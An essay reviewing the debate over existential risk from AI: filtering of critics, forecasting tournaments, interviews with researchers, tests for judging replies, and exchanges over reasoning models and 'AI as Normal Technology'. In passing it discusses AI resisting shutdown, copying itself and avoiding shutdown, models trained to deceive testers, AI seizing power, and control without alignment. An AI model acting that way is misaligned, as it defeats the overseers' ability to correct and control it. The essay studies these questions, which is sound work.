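The critics can look foolish even when they are the majority. Suppose an argument has five steps, and each step convinces 80% of the listeners who accepted the earlier ones. Only about 33% accept the whole argument. The other two thirds are the majority, but each of them has rejected a step that four out of five listeners found convincing.

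A writer called 1a3orn, whom Noosphere89 quotes, added that a weak early step can protect later ones from scrutiny. Some fraudsters send e-mails so implausible that only very credulous people answer, so they waste no time on anyone else. Similarly, if the first step in an argument drives away careful readers, few of them will examine the fourth. An abrasive leader can drive them away too. The later steps may then lack good objections only because the people who could have made them had stopped reading.

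The filter also applies to sceptical writing about AI. Someone who finds the first few articles about AI hype unconvincing will probably stop reading them, so most people who know that literature well will agree with it.

There is some evidence that people do drop out early. *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* draws on interviews with 22 sceptics among effective altruists, people who try to find the most effective ways to do good. Its author had noticed that some sceptics in this community had well-reasoned arguments, while others relied on arguments that someone had already convincingly refuted. The latter hadn't come across the refutation and had stopped thinking about the subject. This fits Trammell's model, but we would also expect it if the pessimists were right and many people gave up too soon. The model shows that the survivors' agreement is uninformative, but it doesn't show that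 they are mistaken.

Raemon, a LessWrong user, gave a better version of the pessimists' reply, which is that critics did engage with the arguments but did so badly. At first Raemon worried that clever people could make a false case sound convincing. Over four years Raemon read the critics' replies, including Robin Hanson's, and found the case more credible because the critics didn't seem to understand or address its main points.

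Readers can check this claim against individual exchanges, and Raemon's judgement doesn't fit all of them. For instance, Hanson had the stronger argument when a pessimist answered some of his points by assuming that the AI was already superintelligent. Raemon is also one of the people who stayed, and in Trammell's model all such people find the critics' reasons mistaken. Noosphere89 replied that bad criticism is some evidence, but that the filter limits how much anyone can learn from it.

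### Sempere and Bensinger

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2023) used Trammell's model to argue against very high estimates of the danger, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. He still considered the risk important and put it at about 10%. But he thought a small, intelligent community had spent years producing arguments for the danger, and no community had put as much effort into arguments against it. A member of his forecasting group explained that people who hear the case and think the chance is one in a million usually go and do something else, so nobody writes the strongest version of the sceptic's case.

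Sempere had also heard pessimists say that each newcomer has their own reason for disagreeing, and that discussing that reason could convince the newcomer. In Trammell's model, a believer can likewise defeat the critics one at a time. Sempere would rather collect all the objections and weigh them together against the whole case.

Rob Bensinger, who worked on research communications at MIRI, disagreed. He thought people might have put more effort into arguing against the danger than for it, but that most of this effort was shallow, the kind that wins an argument at the office. Swoboda and colleagues support him on the shallowness, writing in 2025 that scepticism about existential risk had received little rigorous treatment despite extensive press coverage. But this also supports Sempere, who complained that nobody had worked out the sceptic's case as thoroughly as the pessimist's.

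Bensinger mainly answered that the dispute is old. He argued that even if one side works ten times as hard as the other, this matters much less for the thousandth argument than for the tenth, because by then most of the important considerations have surfaced and readers can examine them for themselves. This is a good answer to the worry that nobody has thought of some simple objection. It is weaker against an objection that would take a specialist years to develop, because specialists who found the case absurd had little reason to spend those years on it.

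Sempere remarked that nobody worked for a "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" to argue that Bensinger was wrong. Bensinger replied that MIRI was founded to build advanced AI as quickly as possible, and became worried only after its founders examined their own assumptions. Its first big donor, the investor Peter Thiel, stopped supporting it when he found it too gloomy. This is evidence that the founders weren't drawn to pessimism at the start and didn't profit from adopting it. It is weaker evidence about the people who joined once MIRI was known for its warnings.

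One way around the filter is to pay people to return. Another reader pointed out that a funder had offered very large prizes for arguments that the risk was small, but little of value had appeared before the funder cancelled them. This counts somewhat against Sempere, though a critic who needed years to build a case couldn't have finished in time. A better test would be to pay people with no opinion on AI to study the whole case and publish their conclusions, even if they would have preferred to stop after the first round. Experiments in which opponents have to study each other's arguments come close to this.

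### How to decline

Examining an unusual argument properly takes a long time. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, set aside a few weeks to decide what he thought about the danger but needed several months. If each examination took three months, a person who met ten such arguments in a year would need thirty months to study them.

So people have to decline most invitations to argue. This is reasonable for someone who has good independent grounds for doubt, or who can't judge the argument but knows of reliable people who can. Whether it is reasonable also depends on what the person has to decide. A teacher who hears the pessimist's case at dinner need not pursue it, but a minister who is drafting a law on AI should study the case or appoint someone to do so. A columnist who publishes an attack on the case can't use lack of time as an excuse, because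 they chose to write about it.

Someone who rejects an argument without finding its flaw should say so. An honest reply would be "I can't find the mistake, but I'm easily persuaded on this subject, and the experts I trust think the conclusion is unlikely." Replying "People debunked that years ago" is honest only if the speaker has seen the debunking and can say where it is.

Mockery can backfire. In *Contra Kavanagh On Fideism*, Alexander recalls reading as a teenager that vast underwater ruins proved Atlantis existed. When he looked for the sceptics' answer, he found them laughing at believers, calling them racists and asking whether they thought they were smarter than all the world's historians. Only the believers had offered him any evidence. A busy sceptic could have helped him by pointing to one good explanation of how such formations arise naturally.

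Fantl warns that people who argue with their minds made up may have to insincerely pretend that they could be persuaded. They should name anything that would change their minds, and if no argument would, admitting it saves everyone time. A pessimist who doesn't want to read another plan for controlling superintelligence could say: "I haven't read your plan, and I expect it to fail because the last ten did. I'll read it if it catches a model that someone has secretly trained to deceive its testers."

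## Do opponents move closer when they have to answer each other?

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice asked people who disagree about AI to spend weeks or months answering each other's arguments. Most kept roughly the views they started with. People changed their minds more often in a series of interviews with AI researchers, most of whom had never heard of AI alignment.

### Prizes for persuasion

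The Institute's first attempt was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and disease. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams online. The Institute paid prizes to the people whose explanations their teammates found most useful.

The tournament could pay for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, but not about 2100. For distant questions, it asked participants for their own estimates without paying for them, and paid participants for predicting what others would say. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains this method, called reciprocal scoring. People who have to guess the answers of good forecasters, without seeing them, should do best by working out the truth and assuming that the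 others will too. But if all the forecasters share a mistake, the method rewards them for repeating it. In the tournament, people who scored well on this measure gave lower estimates of the risk. Hadshar points out that the superforecasters scored better only because they were better at predicting each other, perhaps because they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, gave the before and after figures for AI in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the AI experts' fell from 6% to 3%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

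Karger doubts that persuasion explains even this much, because public attention to AI safety was growing at the time. Dropout may also have had an effect. About half of the experts left, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and a median can fall because people leave. If five experts say 1%, 2%, 6%, 10% and 20%, their median is 6%. If the two most worried leave, the median falls to 2%, even though nobody has changed their mind.

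Karger read the discussions as they happened and found that their quality varied widely. In one kind of exchange, an expert cited the risk estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster answered that this was only one philosopher's opinion. The reply was relevant because the expert had relied on Ord's authority. But neither discussed Ord's reasons, so neither gave the other anything new to consider. People did change their forecasts when someone pointed out a particular fact they had overlooked.

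After the tournament, the Institute asked participants to suppose that AGI arrived by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 from about 0.2% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The two groups' different expectations about when AGI will arrive therefore explain only part of their disagreement, because the experts' estimate was still six times as high under the same assumption.

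### Eleven against eleven

Some critics of the tournament said it covered too many subjects, or that its experts did not represent the case for worry well. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore ran a smaller project on AI alone in April and May 2023. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes how 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it read background material, wrote to each other and talked on video calls over eight weeks. They estimated the chance of an "existential catastrophe", meaning extinction or a collapse of the population or the economy lasting at least a million years.

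| | Sceptical group | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 9 superforecasters, 2 experts | 11 experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
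| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the growing attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release, not to anything their opponents had said. The groups agreed that very capable AI was likely this century and that it might eventually do great harm. They disagreed mainly about how soon the harm could come.

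The participants also looked for cruxes, points where a change of mind would change a person's conclusion, and wanted ones that could be settled by 2030. The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar body would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

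An example shows why even a good crux may narrow a disagreement so little. Suppose a concerned person puts the risk at 25%, thinks METR is as likely as not to find these abilities, and would move to 28% if it did and 22% if it didn't. A sceptic at 0.1% gives the finding a 1% chance, and would move to 1% if METR made it but hardly move otherwise. Their estimates are now 24.9 points apart. The concerned person expects the gap to average about 24.5 points after the answer, while the sceptic expects about 22. Each expects only the other to move closer on average, because nobody can expect evidence to shift their own estimate in a particular direction. If both gave the finding the same probability, neither could expect the gap to shrink.

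The sceptics said they would move most if superforecasters changed their minds by 2030, and the concerned group said the same about alignment researchers. Both groups said they would move less if the other side's experts changed their minds. This may be reasonable, since people have more reason to follow experts they trust. But it means a growing consensus on one side would do little to persuade the other.

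Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were weak cruxes, although people argue about them constantly. However, the Institute measured each question separately, and several surprising answers together might shift people's views more. Karger adds that nobody knows how well people can predict their own changes of mind.

One reader objected that the definition of catastrophe excludes a case in which an AI permanently takes control of the world while millions of people survive and the economy keeps growing. The Institute had also asked for the chance that, before 2100, more than 60% of people would die within a five-year period. The medians were 1% for the sceptics and 32% for the concerned group, so the gap between them does not depend on the exact number of survivors. But this question also excludes a takeover that kills few people.

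### Ninety-seven conversations

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, 92 of them chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. Gates writes in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* that each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The researchers responded to two arguments that Gates presented: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that they will have a reason to resist being shut down.

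Shermohammed and Gates (2023), in *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, report that the researchers were split on both arguments. Those who rejected the first often said that ordinary development would solve the problem, that people would test systems before using them, or that AI did not need to be perfectly aligned. Some pointed out that humans have conflicting aims too. The most common objections to the second were that designers would not give an AI goals that led it to resist shutdown, and that people or other AIs would supervise it.

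Gates asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their mind about anything during the interview, and 24 (41%) said yes. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their mind, and if none of the other 39 had, the share would be 25% of all 97. Five or six months later, 51% of those who answered a follow-up said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work.

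These figures can't be compared directly with the Institute's. A researcher could report a changed belief without thinking catastrophe was any more likely, and Gates did not record how much anyone's estimate of the risk changed. The interviews also tested persuasion in only one direction. But they suggest that people are easier to persuade when the subject is new to them. Only 41% of all the interviewees had heard of AI alignment, whereas people in the Institute's studies had often heard the main arguments many times. Of the 30 researchers who said at some point that AGI would never arrive, nine also gave a date for it, in several cases later in the same conversation.

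### Whose forecasts came true?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares the groups. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI later achieved.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
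| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the experts did better on all four questions. On each one, they gave the actual result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the questions were independent, multiplying these ratios would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But they are not independent, because all four results depend on how fast AI models improved.

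The experts also expected rapid change in climate technology, where they did less well. They predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the superforecasters predicted $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and members of both groups typically did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change, or that existing trends would continue. That gives some support to people who expect the world to change slowly. But a rule that nothing changes would also predict humanity's survival every year, and would be wrong only in the year humanity went extinct.

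Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. One reason, according to Karger, is that people who disagreed about extinction often made similar short-range forecasts, so the results could not show which of them was right about extinction.

Correct forecasts of AI's abilities also support only the pessimist's first premise, that AI will become extremely powerful. The mathematics medal was consistent with the views of the sceptics in the 2023 project, who already expected very capable AI by 2100. But if it arrives sooner than they expected, there will be more time before 2100 for something to go wrong, so they have some reason to raise their estimates of the risk.

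Superforecasters have since moved closer to experts on how much AI will matter. In 2025, and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a separate panel to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. If AGI arrives this century, the median superforecaster now expects it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050.

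This was a survey, not a debate, so the change may be due more to what AI had done in the meantime than to anyone's arguments. The change was also in views about how important AI will be, not how dangerous. About 70% of the superforecasters and 58% of the experts expected AI to have a good effect on the United States over the next 20 years.

### Why the gap lasts

Poor discussion probably explains some of the disagreement in the tournament. Participants who commented on Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) complained about hasty notes, anonymous teammates and feedback that took more than a week. The 2023 project had video calls and fewer people, and the Institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's position left out that group's first point,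 that survival requires many things to go right.

Lack of familiarity better explains disagreement among AI researchers in general. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that many of them knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety. Explaining those ideas might change some of their minds, as Gates's interviews did, but it would do little to change the minds of people who have already spent 80 hours on the subject.

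More time might help. Karger sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have produced agreement, but nobody has tried it. Opponents in other fields do sometimes change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked scientists who had worked with their opponents whether either side had changed its beliefs. About 34% said yes, 24% said no, and 41% said it was complicated. Those scientists could often run a study on the point in dispute, but nobody can test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

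The Institute found stronger evidence for a difference in background views. The two groups used different reference classes. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans. In the tournament, people who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and disease, which suggests that some people think the world is more fragile than others do. But Karger notes that people might also rate the other dangers highly because they expect AI to make them worse. Asking about something unconnected with AI, such as how close the world came to nuclear war during the Cold War, could separate these explanations.

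The groups also disagreed about how far to trust arguments with many steps. A forum reader suggested that this follows from the burden of proof, because a sceptic can point out that nothing like this has happened before, while a pessimist needs several steps to explain why the future will be different. Another reader agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good excuse for making them. The concerned group, however, thought it was survival that required many things to go right. The two sides therefore disagree about which outcome needs the long argument, and asking for a shorter one does not settle that disagreement.

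Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest the less flattering explanation that people look for evidence to confirm their views when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. The first pattern would also appear if they sincerely thought the danger would come from much more powerful systems. The overestimate is harder to explain that way, but it could arise if they mostly talked to people who shared their worry. The suggested explanation could also apply to sceptics, whose forecasts about 2100 are just as unlikely to embarrass them.

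All these results come from small and unusual groups. The Institute chose the 22 people in the 2023 project because they disagreed, and found the concerned ones through its funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism community. Under Trammell's filtering model, the arguments had already convinced the concerned participants. In the tournament, 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Neither study had a control group that read the same material without meeting opponents, so the effect of the debate itself is uncertain.

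The very small percentages are also hard to interpret. When the Institute asked several hundred members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, the median answer was 2%. After it showed them the chances of some rare events, such as being killed by lightning, the median fell to 1 in 30 million. Some picked the lowest number on offer. Superforecasters are more used to probabilities, but whether they answer 0.1% or 0.01% may still depend partly on how the question is asked.

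Karger thinks opponents might agree more easily on what to do than on how large the risk is. One sceptic in the 2023 project wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". When the tournament's organisers asked both groups how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks, both gave the largest share to AI. But the money was hypothetical and already set aside for existential risks, so their answers don't show that they would agree on a measure that requires large sacrifices, such as a pause in AI development.

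## How can a reader tell whether a reply meets the objection?

Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci (2015) argue in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious* that lists of fallacies seldom separate good arguments from bad ones. Many textbooks teach readers to recognise bad arguments from such lists, which include fallacies such as attacking the speaker, or assuming that one event caused another because it came first.

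### The fallacy fork

Boudry and colleagues call the problem the "fallacy fork". If a fallacy is defined strictly, hardly anyone commits it. Few people believe, for example, that whenever one event follows another, the first must have caused the second. If the definition is loosened to fit what people actually say, it also covers reasonable arguments. Someone who feels sick a few hours after eating a mushroom has good reason to suspect the mushroom. They have less reason if they get airsick and their plane has just taken off. Both arguments have the same form, so a reader has to ask how likely the sickness was without the mushroom.

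Arguments from a lack of evidence vary in the same way. Sceptics rejected stories of satanic cults that sacrificed babies because nobody had found bodies or noticed missing children. Creationists reject evolution because some intermediate fossils are missing. The first argument is much better, since murdered babies would probably leave traces, while very few animals leave fossils. An optimist who points out that nobody has caught an AI plotting a takeover makes the same kind of argument, and its strength depends on how likely people would be to catch an AI that was.

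Boudry reports that the sceptical blogger Steven Novella, who thinks clear fallacies are common, told him he needed to "get out more". Even if Novella is right, a reader can't tell from a label whether a particular argument is fallacious. People also use labels to avoid arguments. When scientists attribute global warming to carbon emissions, for example, deniers accuse them of confusing sequence with cause. In *The Fallacy Fallacy*, a later restatement for Persuasion, Boudry adds that students who are required to find fallacies but can't will widen the definition until they can.

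Boudry and colleagues recommend asking a question instead of making an accusation. If someone attacks a speaker's character, a listener can ask how the criticized trait affects the speaker's claim. The critic can then give a good reason if they have one.

The kind of criticism determines what each side owes the other. Suppose a company says that its model can reason. It owes a clarification to anyone who asks what "reason" means, and an argument to anyone who asks why they should believe it. The questioners don't have to prove anything, but a critic who says "It can't reason" has made a claim and owes an argument too. A critic who says only "You won't convince me" owes less, but should at least explain what is missing so that the company can supply it. A critic who accuses the company of cheating is no longer discussing the model, and has to say which rule the company broke.

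### Five tests

These five questions apply to any reply, whichever side gives it:

1. Restatement: can the person replying restate the objection so that its author accepts it?
2. Target: which premise or inference does the reply attack?
3. Substitution: would the same reply work equally well against a sound objection?
4. Reversal: would the person accept this reply from the other side?
5. Withdrawal: what would make the person withdraw it?

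Restating the objection to the objector's satisfaction matters because a reply to a different claim doesn't answer the objection. This test can be unfair to the person replying when the objector keeps changing position. One man told Yudkowsky first that every AI is automatically ethical and then that safety is too hard, so no restatement would have satisfied him for long. In that case, it is enough to quote what the objector said and answer that.

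A reader can tell whether a reply bears on an argument by looking for the premise or step it disputes. A reply can dispute a real premise and still achieve little if the argument doesn't depend on it. For example, if a critic lists ten accidents involving AI and one turns out to be invented, the other nine can still support the critic's point. The test can also count against someone who is right, such as a person who rejects a proof that 1 = 0 but can't find the false step.

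The substitution test asks whether people could give the same reply just as easily to a good objection as to a bad one. If they could, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the reply is no evidence that the objection is bad. "People said that about trains too" is an example. But the test is too strict where sound cases almost never occur. A patent office that rejects every perpetual motion machine unread would also reject one that worked, but it could turn away a thousand inventors this way without making a mistake.

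Reversal exposes double standards, such as trusting expert surveys only when they support one's own view. It misleads when the two sides' situations differ. For instance, if a tester gets a bonus for approving models, that is a much better reason to doubt the tester's verdict of "safe" than a verdict of "unsafe".

A reader can ask what would make someone withdraw a reply, to see whether evidence could count against it. The answer is little help in deciding whether to build a superintelligence if the evidence would come only after it was built. For example, a pessimist might promise to reconsider after a superintelligence has run the world for a century without hurting anyone, and an optimist might do so after one has seized power.

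### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of language models that write out their working before they answer. They gave the models four kinds of puzzle and made each one harder by adding pieces. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of *n* discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the minimum number of moves.

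The models solved small puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size. As they approached that size they showed less working, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning had basic limits, and some capability sceptics took the results as proof that language models do not reason at all.

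Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, naming the model Claude Opus as a co-author. Lawsen made three main points: the longest solutions exceeded the models' output limits, some of the puzzles had no solution, and the models did well when asked for a program to print the moves for 15 discs. Lawsen later said the piece began as a joke and contained mistakes, but readers can still check each point without trusting its author.

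The point about output limits undercuts the inference from a wrong answer to an inability to reason. How far it succeeds depends on how many moves a model could write before reaching its limit. At the table's assumed rate of about 10 tokens per move, the models' limit of about 64,000 tokens leaves room for about 6,400 moves.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Fits within 64,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
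| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Yes |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Yes |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Yes |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | No |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | No |

The models were already failing at about 10 discs, where the solution would have fit within the output limit even if they had written every move twice. So the limit explains the failures on the largest puzzles, but not why they began on smaller ones.

The unsolvable puzzles involved pairs of people crossing a river in a small boat, with rules about who may be left with whom. Six or more pairs cannot cross if the boat holds only three people. It is a mistake to mark a model wrong for failing an impossible puzzle. Lawsen could not have made the same complaint about a solvable puzzle, so this point passes the substitution test. But some models had also failed with three pairs, who can cross in 11 moves.

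When the objection is restated, Lawsen's point about programs answers it less well. Shojaee and colleagues found that models failed even when told the method, so part of their claim was that models can't reliably carry out a long method. Writing a program shows that a model knows the method, which is a different ability from carrying it out.

Reversal is a problem for the sceptics because their argument would also apply to people. Most people would make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves, and nobody would conclude from this that they can't reason. A sceptic who draws that conclusion about a model needs to explain the difference, for instance by showing that people notice when they have lost their place and models don't.

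Both sides had made claims that further experiments could test. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked models for only a few moves at a time, so the length of the answer was no longer a problem. The models still went wrong at around eight discs. But given only solvable river puzzles, they solved some with more than 100 pairs. Lawsen was therefore largely right about the river puzzles but largely wrong about the discs.

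Later systems have overcome the disc problem too. In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that their system had completed the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave the model the method, had it make one move at a time, and used repeated votes to catch mistakes. Their result shows that people can build systems from such models that solve the puzzle, though not that one model could write out the whole solution in a single attempt. The evidence against the broader conclusion that such models can't reason is stronger still. QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, a successor to these models, scored 97.6% on the research-level problems of FrontierMath Tier 4.

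### Normal or abnormal?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. People first have to turn new methods into products and then change their habits, firms and laws. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep control of AI without drastic policies.

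The AI Futures Project, known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years and to become far more capable as a result. Its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which Scott Alexander helped to write, disputes six of their theses. Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They wrote that the reply "mostly talks past us", declined to answer it point by point, and offered moderated conversations instead.

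The table uses the same rule for both sides. A reply engages if it gives a reason to doubt something the other side relies on. It talks past the thesis if its reason concerns something else, and dismisses the thesis if it sets the thesis aside without such a reason.

| Thesis | AI Futures Project's reply | Narayanan and Kapoor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI will spread slowly | Engages | Engages |
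| AI progress has speed limits | Engages on driving, not on drug trials | Engages |
| Superintelligence is meaningless or impossible | Engages on meaning, partly talks past on human limits | Engages on human limits |
| Control is enough without alignment | Engages | Repeats the thesis |
| Speculative risks deserve less priority | Engages on the distinction, partly talks past on policy | No separate answer |
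| Nobody need plan for the distant future yet | Mostly talks past | Dismisses |

The right-hand column has gaps partly because Narayanan and Kapoor were writing a general guide to their view, so the number of entries doesn't show who argued better.

### Doctors, drivers and red tape

The two sides do answer each other on the spread of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, largely because institutions worry about safety. The AI Futures Project replied that the boldest users determine how fast a technology spreads, and cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. This reply disputes the generalization from cautious institutions to everyone else.

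Narayanan and Kapoor answered that surveys of doctors' AI use include routine jobs such as transcribing notes. In one survey, about 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. This answer is also relevant, but the figures come from surveys with different questions. A survey of how often doctors change a treatment after consulting AI would be more useful to both sides.

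Narayanan and Kapoor also disagree with the AI Futures Project about how to measure adoption. They note that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project objects that hours are a poor measure of importance, since a government official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. The objection is sound, but the example is uncertain because the US government denies using AI to set its tariffs.

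Some of the AI Futures Project's remarks on adoption fail the tests. It says its figures are the lowest they will ever be, which people could say about any product that is still growing, however slowly. In a footnote, it mentions a study in which AI made programmers slower and says this "only adds to our argument", because a useful tool would spread faster than a useless one. If a study had found that AI made programmers faster, the project would presumably have counted that in its favour too. To pass the tests, it would have to say what finding about productivity could count against its argument.

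The argument about speed limits on AI development depends on how much practice an AI needs. Narayanan and Kapoor note that self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because mistakes on the road are dangerous and developers could expand their tests only gradually. The AI Futures Project answers that some teenagers drive passably after 10 or 20 hours, so an AI that learned as efficiently would need far less testing. One reader, who had taught people to ride motorcycles, doubted this comparison because learners steer correctly without being able to explain how. This suggests that they are adapting skills they already have rather than learning from very few examples.

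Better learning would not remove every delay. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention drug testing, and a trial that follows patients for five years takes five years no matter how well an AI learns from the results.

The AI Futures Project thinks the main disagreement is about whether AI will improve itself, but Narayanan and Kapoor think self-improvement matters much less because the most important limits lie outside the technology. The AI Futures Project addresses those limits by suggesting that AI companies could use a superintelligence to persuade officials to cut red tape. Critics can examine this mechanism because it is specific, but it assumes that the superintelligence already exists and that officials would be persuaded.

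Both sides can also protect their positions from evidence. The AI Futures Project says that self-improvement will make Narayanan and Kapoor's claims about what AI can't do "moot", but the same reply could be made to any claimed limit, real or not. Narayanan and Kapoor say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis, because it concerns how society absorbs AI. That is consistent, but it means that advances in AI can do little to test the thesis. They accept that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. The AI Futures Project refers readers to its separate forecasts for the reasons for its prediction.

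Slow adoption would not make AI safe in every respect, because an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI, as Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in *AI as Normal Technology* in May 2026. Their argument about misuse depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do. The writer Derek Thompson had accepted their view of the economy while rejecting their view of the risks, which is a consistent position. Stable employment does not answer the worry about criminals adopting AI quickly, and such adoption does not refute the forecast for employment.

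The AI Futures Project agrees that monitoring and auditing might keep AI under control indefinitely if it stays as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, but doubts that it will. It argues that ordinary security measures stop ordinary criminals but not Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor repeat that control without alignment doesn't seem particularly hard, but they don't explain how it would work against an opponent that strong.

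### Snakes, savannahs and forecasters

Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can rank species on a single scale of intelligence. The AI Futures Project answers with a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, which uses the same reasoning to "prove" that no machine can be larger than a human. It's hard to say whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet plainly is. This is a good use of substitution, because something is wrong with reasoning that would also refute an obvious truth. The parody doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's other point, that power matters more than intelligence when judging AI's effects.

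The exchange about human limits went less well. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially people working in teams with simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project replied that there is no reason to expect evolution on the African savannah to have produced the best possible forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor had explicitly rejected the idea that biology sets the limit. They think human ability comes largely from training and tools, and keeps improving. So the savannah argument fails the restatement test, even though the AI Futures Project quoted the words about teams and tools.

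In their clarification, Narayanan and Kapoor count AI among the tools that improve human abilities. But if the human team may copy the AI's forecasts, it can always do about as well as the AI, so the prediction can't fail. To test the prediction, contest organisers would have to limit the humans to simple tools, as the original wording implies. If AI won clearly and repeatedly under those rules, that would be a reason to withdraw the prediction.

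### The same standard for trust and takeover

Reversal is most useful in the dispute about speculative risks. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if nobody yet knows whether it is above zero. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements settled the question. They also call a catastrophe from misaligned AI speculative, but not nuclear war. The AI Futures Project answers that forecasters are guessing about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%.

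Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about AI eroding social trust, though nobody has a precise model of that either. If they demand a model for misalignment but not for the loss of trust, they need to justify the difference. They could say that governments need stronger evidence to restrict people's freedom than to fund research. Their essay supports this distinction, but a pessimist could then ask for misalignment research to be funded on the same terms as research on trust.

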